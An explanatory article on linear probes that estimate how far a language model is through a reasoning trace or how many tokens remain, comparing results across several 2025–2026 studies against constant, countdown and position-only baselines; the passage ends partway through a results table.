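# Linear encoding of generation progress and remaining length in language model hidden states

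## What does it mean to read a model's progress from its hidden states?

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in the procedure except a hard upper limit fixes the length of the text in advance. Several research groups nevertheless reported in 2025 and 2026 that they could estimate, partway through a text, how much of it the model had written or how much remained, using a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, drew a progress bar for models that reason at length before they answer. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, estimated the number of tokens left in a response. Such estimates could help a user decide whether to wait or an operator schedule requests on a server. It is harder to determine what information the estimates use.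 They could reflect a plan for the rest of the text or a running estimate of the work left, or they could come only from the current position and the words that tend to appear near the end.

### From tokens to hidden states

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule then picks one to add to the text. Generation ends when the rule picks the stop token, which is also in the vocabulary, or when the text reaches a length limit set by the operator. The picks are usually somewhat random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths on different runs.

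Every token passes through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a vector of a thousand or more numbers, called its hidden state at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, explains how layers update this vector. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward module, which transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the hidden state at layer ℓ is the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. In models that generate text, attention cannot use later tokens, so the hidden state at token 500 depends only on the prompt and the first 500 tokens. Any information it contains about the ending must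 therefore be a forecast.

Reasoning models work through a problem in a reasoning trace, between a start-thinking and an end-thinking marker, before they write the answer. Eisenstadt and colleagues and Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, measure progress between the two markers, whereas Merzouk and colleagues measure it over the whole completion, up to and including the stop token.

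### Two ways to state progress

Let t be the number of tokens generated so far (the elapsed position) and T the total length of the finished trace or completion. The completed fraction is p = t/T, which rises from near 0 to 1. The remaining length is r = T − t, which falls to 0 at the last token.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues adapted their definition of p from research on search algorithms, where progress is the number of nodes a search has expanded so far divided by the total it will expand. For a reasoning trace, p is the number of tokens written so far divided by that number plus the expected number of tokens remaining. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, so they use the length of the one continuation the model actually produced. Every label therefore depends partly on chance, which adds error that no probe can remove. A second run from the same point in the trace could stop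 much sooner, and the same hidden state would then be labeled with a different p.

The two targets are easy to convert into each other, but only for someone who also knows t. From T = t/p it follows that

r = t/p − t = t(1 − p)/p.

Suppose a model has written 500 tokens of a 2,000-token trace, so the true p is 0.25 and 1,500 tokens remain. A readout of 0.20 would imply 2,000 tokens remaining, and a readout of 0.30 would imply about 1,167. An error of five percentage points therefore puts the estimate off by 333 to 500 tokens. For small errors, the error in tokens is roughly the error in p multiplied by T/p, where T is the total length, so the same error in p matters most early in the trace. At token 1,800, where p is 0.90 and 200 tokens remain, readouts of 0.85 and 0.95 imply about 318 and 95 tokens remaining.

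Without t, the completed fraction p doesn't determine the number of remaining tokens r. A trace that is a quarter done may have 75 tokens left or 7,500. Accurate predictions of p therefore don't guarantee accurate predictions of r, and results for the two need separate scrutiny.

### How researchers fit a linear probe

To collect data, experimenters let a model generate many traces, record the total length T of each, and discard those that hit the length limit, because their T is unknown. Merzouk and colleagues point out that using the limit as the true length would bias the probe towards underestimating. They keep only traces that ended naturally, so their results hold only for such texts.

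The experimenters then feed each finished text through the same model, with its weights frozen, and store the hidden state at every token. One pass over the whole text is enough because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the pass yields the same vectors that the model computed while writing. The experimenters then give each stored vector h its label, p or r.

The probe predicts the label as w·h + b, where w holds one weight per entry of the hidden state and b is a constant. (Eisenstadt and colleagues leave out the constant and call their weights a "thinking progress vector".) The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the squared error small over all training tokens:

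minimise Σ (w·h + b − y)², where y is the label.

With thousands of correlated entries per vector, many different weight vectors fit the training tokens about equally well, and some of them do badly on new text. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. As *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) notes in setting out the method, the penalty guarantees a unique solution. If X is the table of hidden states, one row per token, and y the column of labels, both centred so that b drops out, then

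w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

with I the identity matrix. The choice of λ has to come from the training data alone. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), for example, cross-validation inside the training set picks it, and any rescaling of the data also uses training examples only. Stepwise training is an alternative to the formula. Merzouk and colleagues train their probes with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and use its weight decay to hold the weights down.

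Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues treat the task as classification. They divide p into ten equal bins and fit one weighted sum per bin. A standard function turns the ten sums into probabilities, and the most probable bin is the prediction. The error is how many bins the prediction is from the true bin.

How experimenters split the data matters as much as the formula. Tokens 700 and 701 of one trace have almost the same context and almost the same label. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can score well by matching the trace, without detecting any general signal. Two answers to the same problem share names, numbers and often a similar length, so putting them in different sets causes the same kind of leak. To prevent this, Eisenstadt and colleagues split their data by problem. They sampled 30 problems per dataset, generated five responses to each, and divided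 them roughly 80 to 20, keeping all responses to a problem in the same set. This leaves only about six test problems per dataset, and the thousands of tokens from those problems are far from independent.

### Why the probe is linear

A large neural network used as a probe could work out the answer by itself, for example by reconstructing the earlier words from the hidden state and learning its own rules for how texts of that kind develop. The probe's success would then reflect its own computation as much as the model's. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues use only linear probes for this reason. Merzouk and colleagues go further and argue that a single linear layer cannot compute its target from weak features.

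A linear probe takes a weighted sum over the thousands of entries in a hidden state. It can combine many faint cues, the obvious candidate being word identity, into a decent estimate, but it cannot multiply cues together or apply different rules in different contexts. If a linear probe succeeds, the hidden state already contains the quantity, or a set of ingredients that add up to it, in nearly finished form.

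There is some evidence that restricting probes to linear functions helps. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes control tasks in which experimenters replace the true labels with random ones, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. Linear probes tend to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while the gap tends to be smaller for nonlinear probes. But a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages, so the information was in a form that a weighted sum could not fully extract.

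### Decodable and used are different things

Researchers call a quantity decodable if a probe can predict it from hidden states, which shows only a correlation. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the two-step procedure, in which researchers train the probe after the model's training is finished and nothing connects the probe's output to the model's task. Later layers may never use the information that the probe found.

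This gap has turned up repeatedly in experiments on other quantities. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's final layer picked out the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors for image patches that contained objects, but those vectors had no causal influence on the model's answer. Vectors from the middle layers did influence the answer, although the count was only weakly decodable from them.

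In a third experiment, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model. Deleting features important for both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features important only for the probe and 1% for random features.

Progress could plausibly be decodable from a model's hidden states without the model using it. A trace tends to open by restating the problem and close by stating a result, so the words written so far correlate with p. Any vector that summarises those words will also correlate with p, whether or not a later computation uses a progress value. Both Eisenstadt and colleagues and Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that decoding alone does not show use. Showing use requires an intervention, such as deleting the decoded direction from the hidden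 states, or steering, which means adding to that direction during generation.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe's error means little without a baseline to compare it with. The weakest baseline is a constant, which predicts the same value at every token. The best constant is the median of the labels under absolute error and the mean under squared error. A probe with lower error than this constant has extracted some kind of information about progress.

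The countdown baseline applies to remaining length. A separate probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and estimates T. The baseline then subtracts one for each token written and never goes below zero. If a probe that reads every hidden state beats this, the states in the middle of the text have added something to the initial estimate. Merzouk and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an invented four-token answer:

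| Predictor | Predicted tokens left at each step | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Constant | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 5.0 |
| Probe at every token | 6, 3, 4, 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown decreases at the right rate but keeps its initial error to the end. The probe's predictions fluctuate because it makes a new estimate at each token, but they are still much closer to the true remaining length.

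The position-only baseline uses t and the distribution of lengths but no hidden states. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues use a simple version that divides the current position by the mean or median length of finished traces. The best possible version is harder to beat because it accounts for which traces are still running. If half of all traces have 1,000 tokens and half have 3,000, then at t = 500 the completed fraction p is either 0.50 or 0.17, and the best guess under squared error is the average, 0.33. At t = 1,500 only the long traces are still running, so p is 0.50, but dividing by the mean length of 2,000 would give 0.75. A probe can therefore beat the simple version without providing any information beyond position.

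### Chance levels

For the completed fraction p, the error of the constant baseline can be calculated in advance. In every trace, whatever its length, p rises in equal steps from near 0 to 1, so tokens pooled from many traces are spread uniformly over that interval. The best constant guess is 0.5. Its mean squared error is the variance of the uniform distribution, the integral of (p − ½)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/12 or about 0.083. Its mean absolute error is the integral of |p − ½| over the same interval, which is 0.25, so a readout that is off by 25 percentage points on average is no better than this guess. Because the variance is 1/12, the share of variation a readout explains is 1 − 12 × (mean squared error), and a mean squared error of 0.02 corresponds to 76%.

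With ten equal bins, the best constant guess is bin 5 or bin 6. From bin 5, the distances to the ten bins are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 2.5. Picking a bin at random gives a larger average error, (n² − 1)/(3n) for n equally likely bins, or 3.3 when n is 10. Both strategies hit the right bin 10% of the time, so accuracy does not distinguish them. The baseline for average error in bins is 2.5, the lower of the two.

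Remaining length has no such universal baseline. If every text had the same length T, r would be spread evenly between 0 and T, and always guessing T/2 would give an average error of T/4. An average error of 50 tokens would then be no better than the constant guess on texts of 200 tokens, but excellent on texts of 2,000, where the constant guess is off by 500 on average. Real datasets mix lengths, and long texts dominate the average because a text of 4,000 tokens supplies forty times as many predictions as one of 100. Researchers therefore have to compute the constant baseline for r separately for each model and dataset.

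## Can a linear probe tell what fraction of a reasoning trace is complete?

Linear probes predict the completed fraction p of a reasoning trace better than chance, but not accurately enough for a precise progress bar. In the larger of the two studies of this, the best probe places about 36% of tokens in the correct tenth of the trace and is off by about one tenth on average. The same study also trained models to write a percentage into their own reasoning, which is a different kind of evidence from a probe.

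### A progress vector from the last layer

Eisenstadt and colleagues studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each model and dataset pair, they used at most 150 traces, including about 30 for testing.

They read hidden states from the last layer only, partly because this layer combines information from all the earlier ones. They also planned to alter the hidden states to see whether the trace got shorter. A change at the last layer affects the choice of the next token but not the stored values that attention reads at later steps.

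The thinking progress vector θ is fitted by minimising squared error, and the estimate for a token with hidden state h is θ·h. This estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, and it is computed without using the estimates for neighbouring tokens. Plotted along a single trace, the raw estimates scatter around the line of true progress.

Eisenstadt and colleagues fitted a two-layer network to the same data to test whether a more flexible probe would do better. Its test error was no lower than the linear vector's, so they kept the vector. This result would be expected if the hidden states already encode progress linearly. But about 24 training problems is very little data for a network with many more weights, and a larger dataset might have shown a difference between the two probes.

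Smoothing helped more. Exponential smoothing replaces each estimate with a weighted average of the new estimate and the previous smoothed value:

sₜ = β·sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·(θ·hₜ), with β between 0 and 1.

Smoothing averages out errors that change from token to token. It can't remove an error that lasts through the whole trace, for example when the trace is unusually long and every estimate is 20 percentage points too high. On MATH-500, the smoothed estimates followed actual progress more closely than the raw estimates did.

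Eisenstadt and colleagues then replaced the smoothing formula with a GRU, a small recurrent network that processes a trace's hidden states in order and retains information from earlier ones. The GRU had lower error than the linear vector on MATH-500, and, according to their project page, its advantage was most noticeable in the transfer to GSM8K. Its estimates also rose smoothly from start to finish.

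However, a GRU isn't a linear readout, and it can count tokens because it reads every trace from the start. If it has counted 600 tokens and has learned that traces usually run to about 1,200, it can output 0.5 without using any information about the reasoning, and its output will rise just as smoothly.

In *Predicting thinking time in Reasoning models*, the first version of their progress study, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences of hidden states and found that it learned to turn token counts into progress values. They then cut windows out of each trace at random starting points so that the network could not count from the beginning. Its best average error was then 0.98 bins, worse than the 0.82 bins of a probe that read one hidden state at a time. (The hidden states themselves may still contain some information about position, so the windows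 may remove only part of the shortcut.) The GRU's lower error may therefore come largely from counting. Training it on random windows would test this directly.

Eisenstadt and colleagues report the thinking progress vector's errors only in charts, so its absolute accuracy is hard to judge. Readers can compare the bars with the mean squared error of a constant guess, which is 0.083. The paper also has no baseline that uses only position, which could do well if answers to similar maths problems have similar lengths. Merzouk and colleagues did test their probes for remaining length against constant, countdown and shuffled-label controls.

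### Ten bins and a larger dataset

The May 2026 revision of the study by Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues uses far more data and reports its errors as numbers. They had three small models write traces for 25,175 questions from OpenR1-Math, a public collection of mathematics problems. DeepScaleR-1.5B is a reasoning model specialised for mathematics, while Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B are general models that can reason before answering. They trained the probes on traces from 22,657 of the questions and evaluated them on traces from the remaining 2,518. The results below are for traces of up to 16,000 tokens. They tested longer traces separately, and accuracy was lower.

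Training penalises the probe by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right bin. Suppose the true bin is 4 and two probes give it the same probability. If one puts the rest of its probability on bin 5 and the other puts it on bin 10, they receive the same penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't reflect the order of the bins.

These are the best results for each model on new questions:

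| Predictor | Tokens in the right bin | Average error in bins |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 10% | 2.50 |
| Probe, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 1.57 |
| Probe, Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 1.43 |
| Probe, Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 1.09 |

The probes are right about three times as often as a constant guess, and their error is 37% to 56% lower. Their misses also tend to be smaller. If the two figures for Qwen3-4B belong to the same probe, its misses are off by 1.7 bins on average, compared with 2.8 for a constant guess's misses. Since training gave no credit for near misses, this suggests that hidden states change gradually over the trace.

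The probes are probably slightly more accurate than the reported errors suggest. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues use the most probable bin as the prediction, which gives the best chance of picking the right bin but doesn't generally minimize the average distance from it. When a probe spreads its probability over several bins, the median of that distribution would usually be a better guess.

Even so, an error of one bin is large for someone waiting for an answer. At the midpoint of an 8,000-token trace, 4,000 tokens remain. A readout 11 percentage points too low implies about 6,300 remaining tokens, and one 11 points too high implies about 2,600.

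The first version of the study had much better figures for DeepScaleR-1.5B, with 47.2% of tokens in the right bin and an average error of 0.82 bins, but the revision replaces them. A drop this large on the same model and kind of task suggests that such results depend heavily on how researchers build the dataset and train the probe, so readers shouldn't give much weight to small differences between published probes.

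Both studies use models trained to reason at length. Other models show signs of something similar. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a path through the hidden states of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen that completes one turn over a chain of reasoning.

### Adding the question does not help

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they also gave the probe a summary of the question, which might have helped because harder questions usually need longer traces. They joined each token's hidden state to a hidden state from the start of the answer, when the model had read the question but written nothing. On benchmark problems, the change for DeepScaleR-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B ranged from 1.9 percentage points better to 7.8 points worse, depending on the layer.

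One reading is that the token's own hidden state already includes whatever is useful about the question, since attention can bring that information in at every step. The first version of the study favours this reading. But the form of the probe gives another reason to expect no gain. With the question included, the score for bin k is

wₖ·h + vₖ·e + bₖ,

where h is the token's hidden state, e is the question state, wₖ and vₖ are the weights for the bin, and bₖ is a constant. The question state e is the same at every token of a trace, so the term vₖ·e raises or lowers the score of a bin by a fixed amount from beginning to end. Every trace spends a tenth of its tokens in each bin, whatever the question, so a fixed shift can't indicate where in the trace a token lies. At most it can correct a bias that the hidden states have on some kinds of question.

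A probe would have to divide the elapsed position by the expected length to make real use of the question. Token 2,000 is early in a trace that will probably run to 10,000 tokens but late in one that will run to 2,500. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't do this division, so the null result doesn't settle how much information the question state contains about the length of the trace.

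### Training models to write a percentage

Simply asking a model how far along a trace is works badly without training. In the first version of their study, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B partial traces with five worked examples and asked for the progress bin. On a normalised scale, the models' errors were 0.73 and 0.87, compared with 0.49 for always guessing the mean.

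They then trained the models to report progress while they reason. In the recipe from the first version, they split existing reasoning traces at paragraph breaks and inserted a progress report about every 250 tokens. Each report is a percentage, calculated from the trace's actual length and placed between two special markers. They trained the models on the annotated text with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training used ordinary next-token prediction, except that errors on report tokens counted five times as much as other errors.

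A model that reports its progress at regular intervals can guess the next report from the earlier ones, without considering the reasoning. If the last three reports were 10%, 20% and 30%, the next is probably 40%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore trained a second set of models with some of the earlier reports masked, so that the models would have to rely less on them. The amount of masking follows a cosine schedule, rising from 0 to 0.5 in the DeepScaleR examples they show.

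Masking reduced the average error of the largest model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.231 to 0.161 on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AMC23 and OlympiadBench). The two smaller models had errors between 0.280 and 0.295 with or without masking. These are poor results, because a model that always wrote "50%" would have an error of about 0.25 if the reports were spread evenly through the trace.

The researchers also tested whether the trained models depend on their earlier reports. In 50 traces per model, they removed all previous reports and had the model write the current one again. The masked Qwen3-4B's error fell from 0.175 to 0.167, so it didn't depend on them. The unmasked version did somewhat worse without them, with its error rising from 0.239 to 0.264.

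Seeing earlier reports raised the masked DeepScaleR-1.5B's error from 0.229 to 0.318, apparently because an early mistake spread to later reports. The trained models also sometimes gave a lower report than the one before, which would rarely happen if they only extrapolated from earlier reports.

### Comparing the reports with trace length

Even with earlier reports removed, the model can still have information about how much text it has written, and combining this with a typical length is enough to give a reasonable percentage. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore compared the reports with their position-only baselines. They calculate the typical lengths for these baselines from the traces under test, so nobody could use them in a live system, but they show how well length alone can predict progress.

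They also ran the models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, to see whether reports stay accurate outside mathematics. The table gives the average errors of the models with masking, next to the best of the length baselines for each model:

| Model | Reports, mathematics | Length baseline, mathematics | Reports, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Length baseline, BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
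|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.256 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.157 | 0.061 |

In mathematics, Qwen3-4B's reports have about a third less error than the baseline, which is the study's best evidence that training adds something beyond length. The result for DeepScaleR-1.5B is doubtful because its error is 0.218 in this comparison but 0.295 in the study's main results, and the higher figure would be worse than the baseline. Qwen3-0.6B does worse than the baseline either way.

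These are still the simple baselines, though, and Qwen3-4B's reports would have a smaller lead over a baseline that accounted for which traces are still running.

Another baseline carries the model's previous report forward to the new position. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, its error is 0.168, almost the same as the new report's 0.162. So the text written since the previous report, at most a few hundred tokens if the reports are spaced as in the training data, improves on the earlier estimate very little on average.

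The baselines suggest that Qwen3-4B reports progress less well on unfamiliar tasks than on mathematics, although its error of 0.157 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, taken alone, would suggest it does as well. Dividing the current position by the median trace length for each task gives an error of 0.061. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same baseline gives an error below 0.01, which is only possible if almost all traces for a task have nearly the same length. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues attribute this to structural regularities in the traces, but many traces reaching the same length limit would produce the same result. In either case, a predictor that knows the typical length can do the task easily, and the trained models still do worse than that predictor.

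### The cost in task accuracy

Training on progress reports made the models worse at solving problems. To find out how much of this was due to the reports, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained each model on the same traces with the reports left out. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over the three sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Before training | Same traces, no reports | With reports | With reports and masking |
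|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.0 | 46.9 | 43.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.0 | 26.1 | 21.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 58.1 |

Most of the loss comes from training on these traces, even without the reports. Adding the reports lowers DeepScaleR-1.5B's score by another three points but slightly raises Qwen3-4B's. A better training set could therefore plausibly avoid much of the loss.

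The damage was more serious on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Qwen3-4B solved 11.7% of the tasks before training and 1.8% after training with masking, and the other trained models solved almost none. The reports from Qwen3-4B trained with masking were reasonably close to the true percentage, even though its traces almost always ended in a wrong answer. This is possible because p measures only how much of the text is complete, not how close the model is to a solution.

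### What the reports add to the probes

If a model can be trained to write accurate progress percentages, then information about progress can reach its output, which a probe alone can't show. But accurate percentages don't show whether the training created an estimate that the original model didn't compute or connected the output to information that the original model already had but didn't use.

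The reports also don't provide separate evidence about linearity. A language model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the entries in its final hidden state (after a rescaling step). If a trained model writes "40%" at the right moment, a linear readout must be able to recover the estimate at that point, because the model's output layer is itself a linear readout. This applies only to the trained model where it writes a report, not to the hidden states of the original model.

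Comparing the reports with probes on the original model is a more informative test. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues took traces from the models trained without masking, deleted the reports, ran the original model on the remaining text, and applied the probe where each report had been. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, the best probe was off by 15.7 percentage points and the reports by 26.7. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 19.2 and 20.9. In these two models, then, the hidden states before training held more information about progress than the trained models' reports did.

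The length of the trace so far could explain much of the probes' success. Dividing that length by the mean trace length gave errors of 18.5 points for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 23.7 for Qwen3-0.6B, only three to five points worse than the best probes. Those probes were also chosen from six by their errors on the test traces, which overstates their advantage. Three of the six probes for Qwen3-0.6B had errors above 25 points, no better than a constant guess.

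Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information correlated with position in the trace, but that much of the measured signal may reflect token position and expected length rather than an estimate of how much reasoning remains.

Qwen3-4B is the exception among the trained models. With masking, its reports were off by 14.4 points on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, better than any probe on the original model and better than the 18.8-point error from using mean length. The comparison with the probes isn't exact, because the masked model wrote its own traces while the probes were run on traces from the unmasked one. Probes on the masked model's traces would be needed to determine whether the training gave Qwen3-4B a better estimate or only made its traces' progress easier to predict.

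## Can a linear probe tell how many tokens remain?

A linear probe can estimate how many tokens remain in an ordinary answer, but usually with a large error. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes for the remaining length r on 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the probe had a lower error than a constant guess in all 20. On natural-language tasks, the probes' error was typically about a quarter lower than the constant guess's. The probes did far better when the model was only counting.

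The remaining length r suits a linear probe better than the completed fraction p. If a hidden state linearly encodes both an estimate of T and the value of t, a weighted sum can compute r as T − t, but it can't do the division that p requires.

### A short history of length prediction

Research on how models track length is older than large language models. *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) described length-counting units inside recurrent translation models, which process a sentence one word at a time.

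Most later work aims to improve how servers schedule requests. A server that runs a language model handles many requests at once, and people wait less on average if short requests don't queue behind long ones, so it helps to estimate how much of each answer is left. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024) introduced TRAIL in *Don't Stop Me Now*, a predictor that makes a new estimate after every token. They trained it on hidden states from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model answered prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset.

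TRAIL divides the range from 0 to 512 remaining tokens into ten bins of about 51 tokens each and assigns a probability to each bin. Its estimate is the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. Shahout and colleagues found that BERT, a small separate language model that predicted the length from the prompt alone, had an average error 2.66 times TRAIL's.

Some of TRAIL's accuracy comes from smoothing. The remaining length falls by one with each token, so TRAIL moves about 1/51 of each bin's probability to the next lower bin. It then multiplies the result by the probabilities from the new hidden state and rescales the products to sum to 1. The final estimate draws on every hidden state so far, which makes it a poor measure of what any single hidden state contains.

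The classifier that Shahout and colleagues describe as linear is a network of two layers with a ReLU between them, a function that sets negative values to zero. It has about 2.1 million weights, whereas a linear classifier for ten bins would need about 41,000.

In *When Will the Tokens End?*, Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025) combined hidden states from layers 8 to 15 at every token, using three models and 1,000 Alpaca prompts. One predictor merges the layers into a single vector and passes it to a small network like TRAIL's. The other treats the layers as nodes of a graph and uses a graph network to pass information between them. The larger graph network was off by an average of 9.5 tokens for Gemma-7B, 13.6 for Mistral-7B and 25.4 for Llama-3-8B.

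These errors look small partly because the texts were short. Most of Llama's responses had no more than 150 tokens, and the study doesn't compare the networks with a constant guess. If every response had exactly 100 tokens, always guessing that 50 remain would also be off by 25 tokens on average. Real responses vary in length, which makes a constant guess less accurate, so the networks probably beat it, but the reported errors don't show by how much.

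The study's relative errors are hard to trust. For the graph network on Gemma-7B, the average error is 9.5 tokens, and the average relative error (the error divided by the true remaining length) is 0.0048. Both figures can be right only if some responses had almost 2,000 tokens left.

Both studies show that hidden states help predict remaining length, but not whether the states encode the estimate linearly, because the studies' nonlinear predictors could have computed much of it themselves.

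### Predictors from 2026

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* that if a model can determine when to write the stop token, its hidden states must contain information about the eventual length. This doesn't follow, because a model only has to determine at each step whether to stop now. A model that stops with probability 1/200 at every step, whatever it has written, will stop eventually, but its expected remaining length is always 200 tokens, and no probe could improve on that guess. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models have more information than this.

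Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, found that a single hidden state is not the best place to look. They worked with speculative decoding, a way of speeding up generation in which a small draft module proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. The draft module takes in hidden states from three depths of the large model and has an attention layer of its own. Wen and colleagues attached a length predictor to it and compared it with a nonlinear network that read the large model's hidden states directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were the average errors during generation:

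| Dataset | Predictor on the draft module | Nonlinear probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 67.6 | 90.4 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 39.4 | 51.2 |
| LMSYS (conversations) | 38.8 | 48.0 |

The extra attention layer is a more likely cause of the advantage than the draft module's training to anticipate upcoming text, which is the explanation Wen and colleagues give. The layer can combine evidence from the whole text, and in their own control experiment, a version trained only to predict length did slightly better during generation than the version that also learned to draft. The layer may also help the predictor count tokens, which is also a problem with the recurrent network of Eisenstadt and colleagues.

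*Spexis* (2026) addresses the narrower task of detecting when the end is near. A three-layer network predicts whether fewer than 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens remain. The share of its positive predictions that were correct was mostly between 70% and 91%, but it caught only 40% to 71% of the cases in which the end was that close. A lower confidence cutoff would catch more of these cases but also produce more false alarms.

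*LEAP* (Yan, Zhong and Li, 2026) uses a linear readout to predict the total length once, from the hidden state of the last prompt token, and then works like the countdown baseline. This design can't show whether hidden states in the middle of an answer contain an updated estimate.

The ranking of these systems can change from one test to another. Xie and colleagues found that their method for predicting length from the prompt had an average error of 111 tokens, compared with 146 for TRAIL. When Yan and colleagues ran both methods on Alpaca prompts with Qwen3-8B, the order reversed, and the method of Xie and colleagues had an error of 242 tokens, compared with 114 for TRAIL. The two tests used different models and texts, so the results don't contradict each other.

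### A linear probe at every token

Merzouk and colleagues fitted a single linear layer and applied it at every token of the answer. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. In Count and Countdown, the model is prompted to count up to or down from a number between 0 and 300, respectively. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice reasoning questions, and TriviaQA of questions with short factual answers. The seventh dataset is a sample of 1,000 problems from OpenThoughts, a collection for training reasoning models.

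OpenThoughts contains long reasoning traces, but Merzouk and colleagues use only its problems and have each model write its own solution. Their instructions ask for step-by-step work on all the natural-language tasks, so the answers include visible reasoning, but they describe no separate thinking phase. Their results therefore apply to ordinary completions of at most 1,024 tokens, whereas Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured p on reasoning traces of up to 16,000 tokens.

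The probe's input is the token's hidden states at all layers, joined into one long vector. With L layers, the estimate is

r̂ = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b,

where h₁ to h_L are the hidden states, w₁ to w_L the weights for each layer, and b a constant. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, so its probe has more than 130,000 weights. Each hidden state is a running sum, which means the probe can also subtract one layer from another and isolate what the layers between them added. In a check on the smaller Qwen3-4B, this combined probe had a lower error than a probe on any single layer.

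Merzouk and colleagues train the probe to minimise the squared error in tokens. This choice affects which texts matter most. Yan and colleagues work out what happens when a readout predicts the square root or the logarithm of a length L instead. For a small error of e tokens, the penalties are approximately:

- raw token count: e²
- square root: e²/(4L)
- logarithm: e²/L²

With raw counts, an error of 10 tokens is penalized equally whether the length is 100 or 1,000. With square roots, the penalty at 1,000 is a tenth of the penalty at 100, and with logarithms it is a hundredth. Yan and colleagues chose square roots, and Wen and colleagues chose logarithms. Merzouk and colleagues use raw counts, which give more weight to positions with many tokens remaining, where errors tend to be largest.

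The study scores the probe by absolute error but trains it on a different loss, so a probe trained on absolute error might do slightly better than the published one.

The training procedure gives the probe a small advantage. It halves the learning rate whenever the error on the evaluation texts stops improving, so the texts used to score the probe also influence its training. This is unlikely to explain a large drop in error, but tuning on a separate set of texts would have avoided the overlap.

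### Results for the 20 pairs

The table gives the probe's average error per token divided by the constant baseline's, so 0.52 means the probe's error is 52% as large. The text counts are from before Merzouk and colleagues removed answers that hit the length limit.

| Dataset | Training / test texts | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 301 / 301 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
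| Countdown | 301 / 301 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 / 1,319 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| MATH | 7,500 / 5,000 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10,000 / 2,256 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| OpenThoughts | 800 / 200 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
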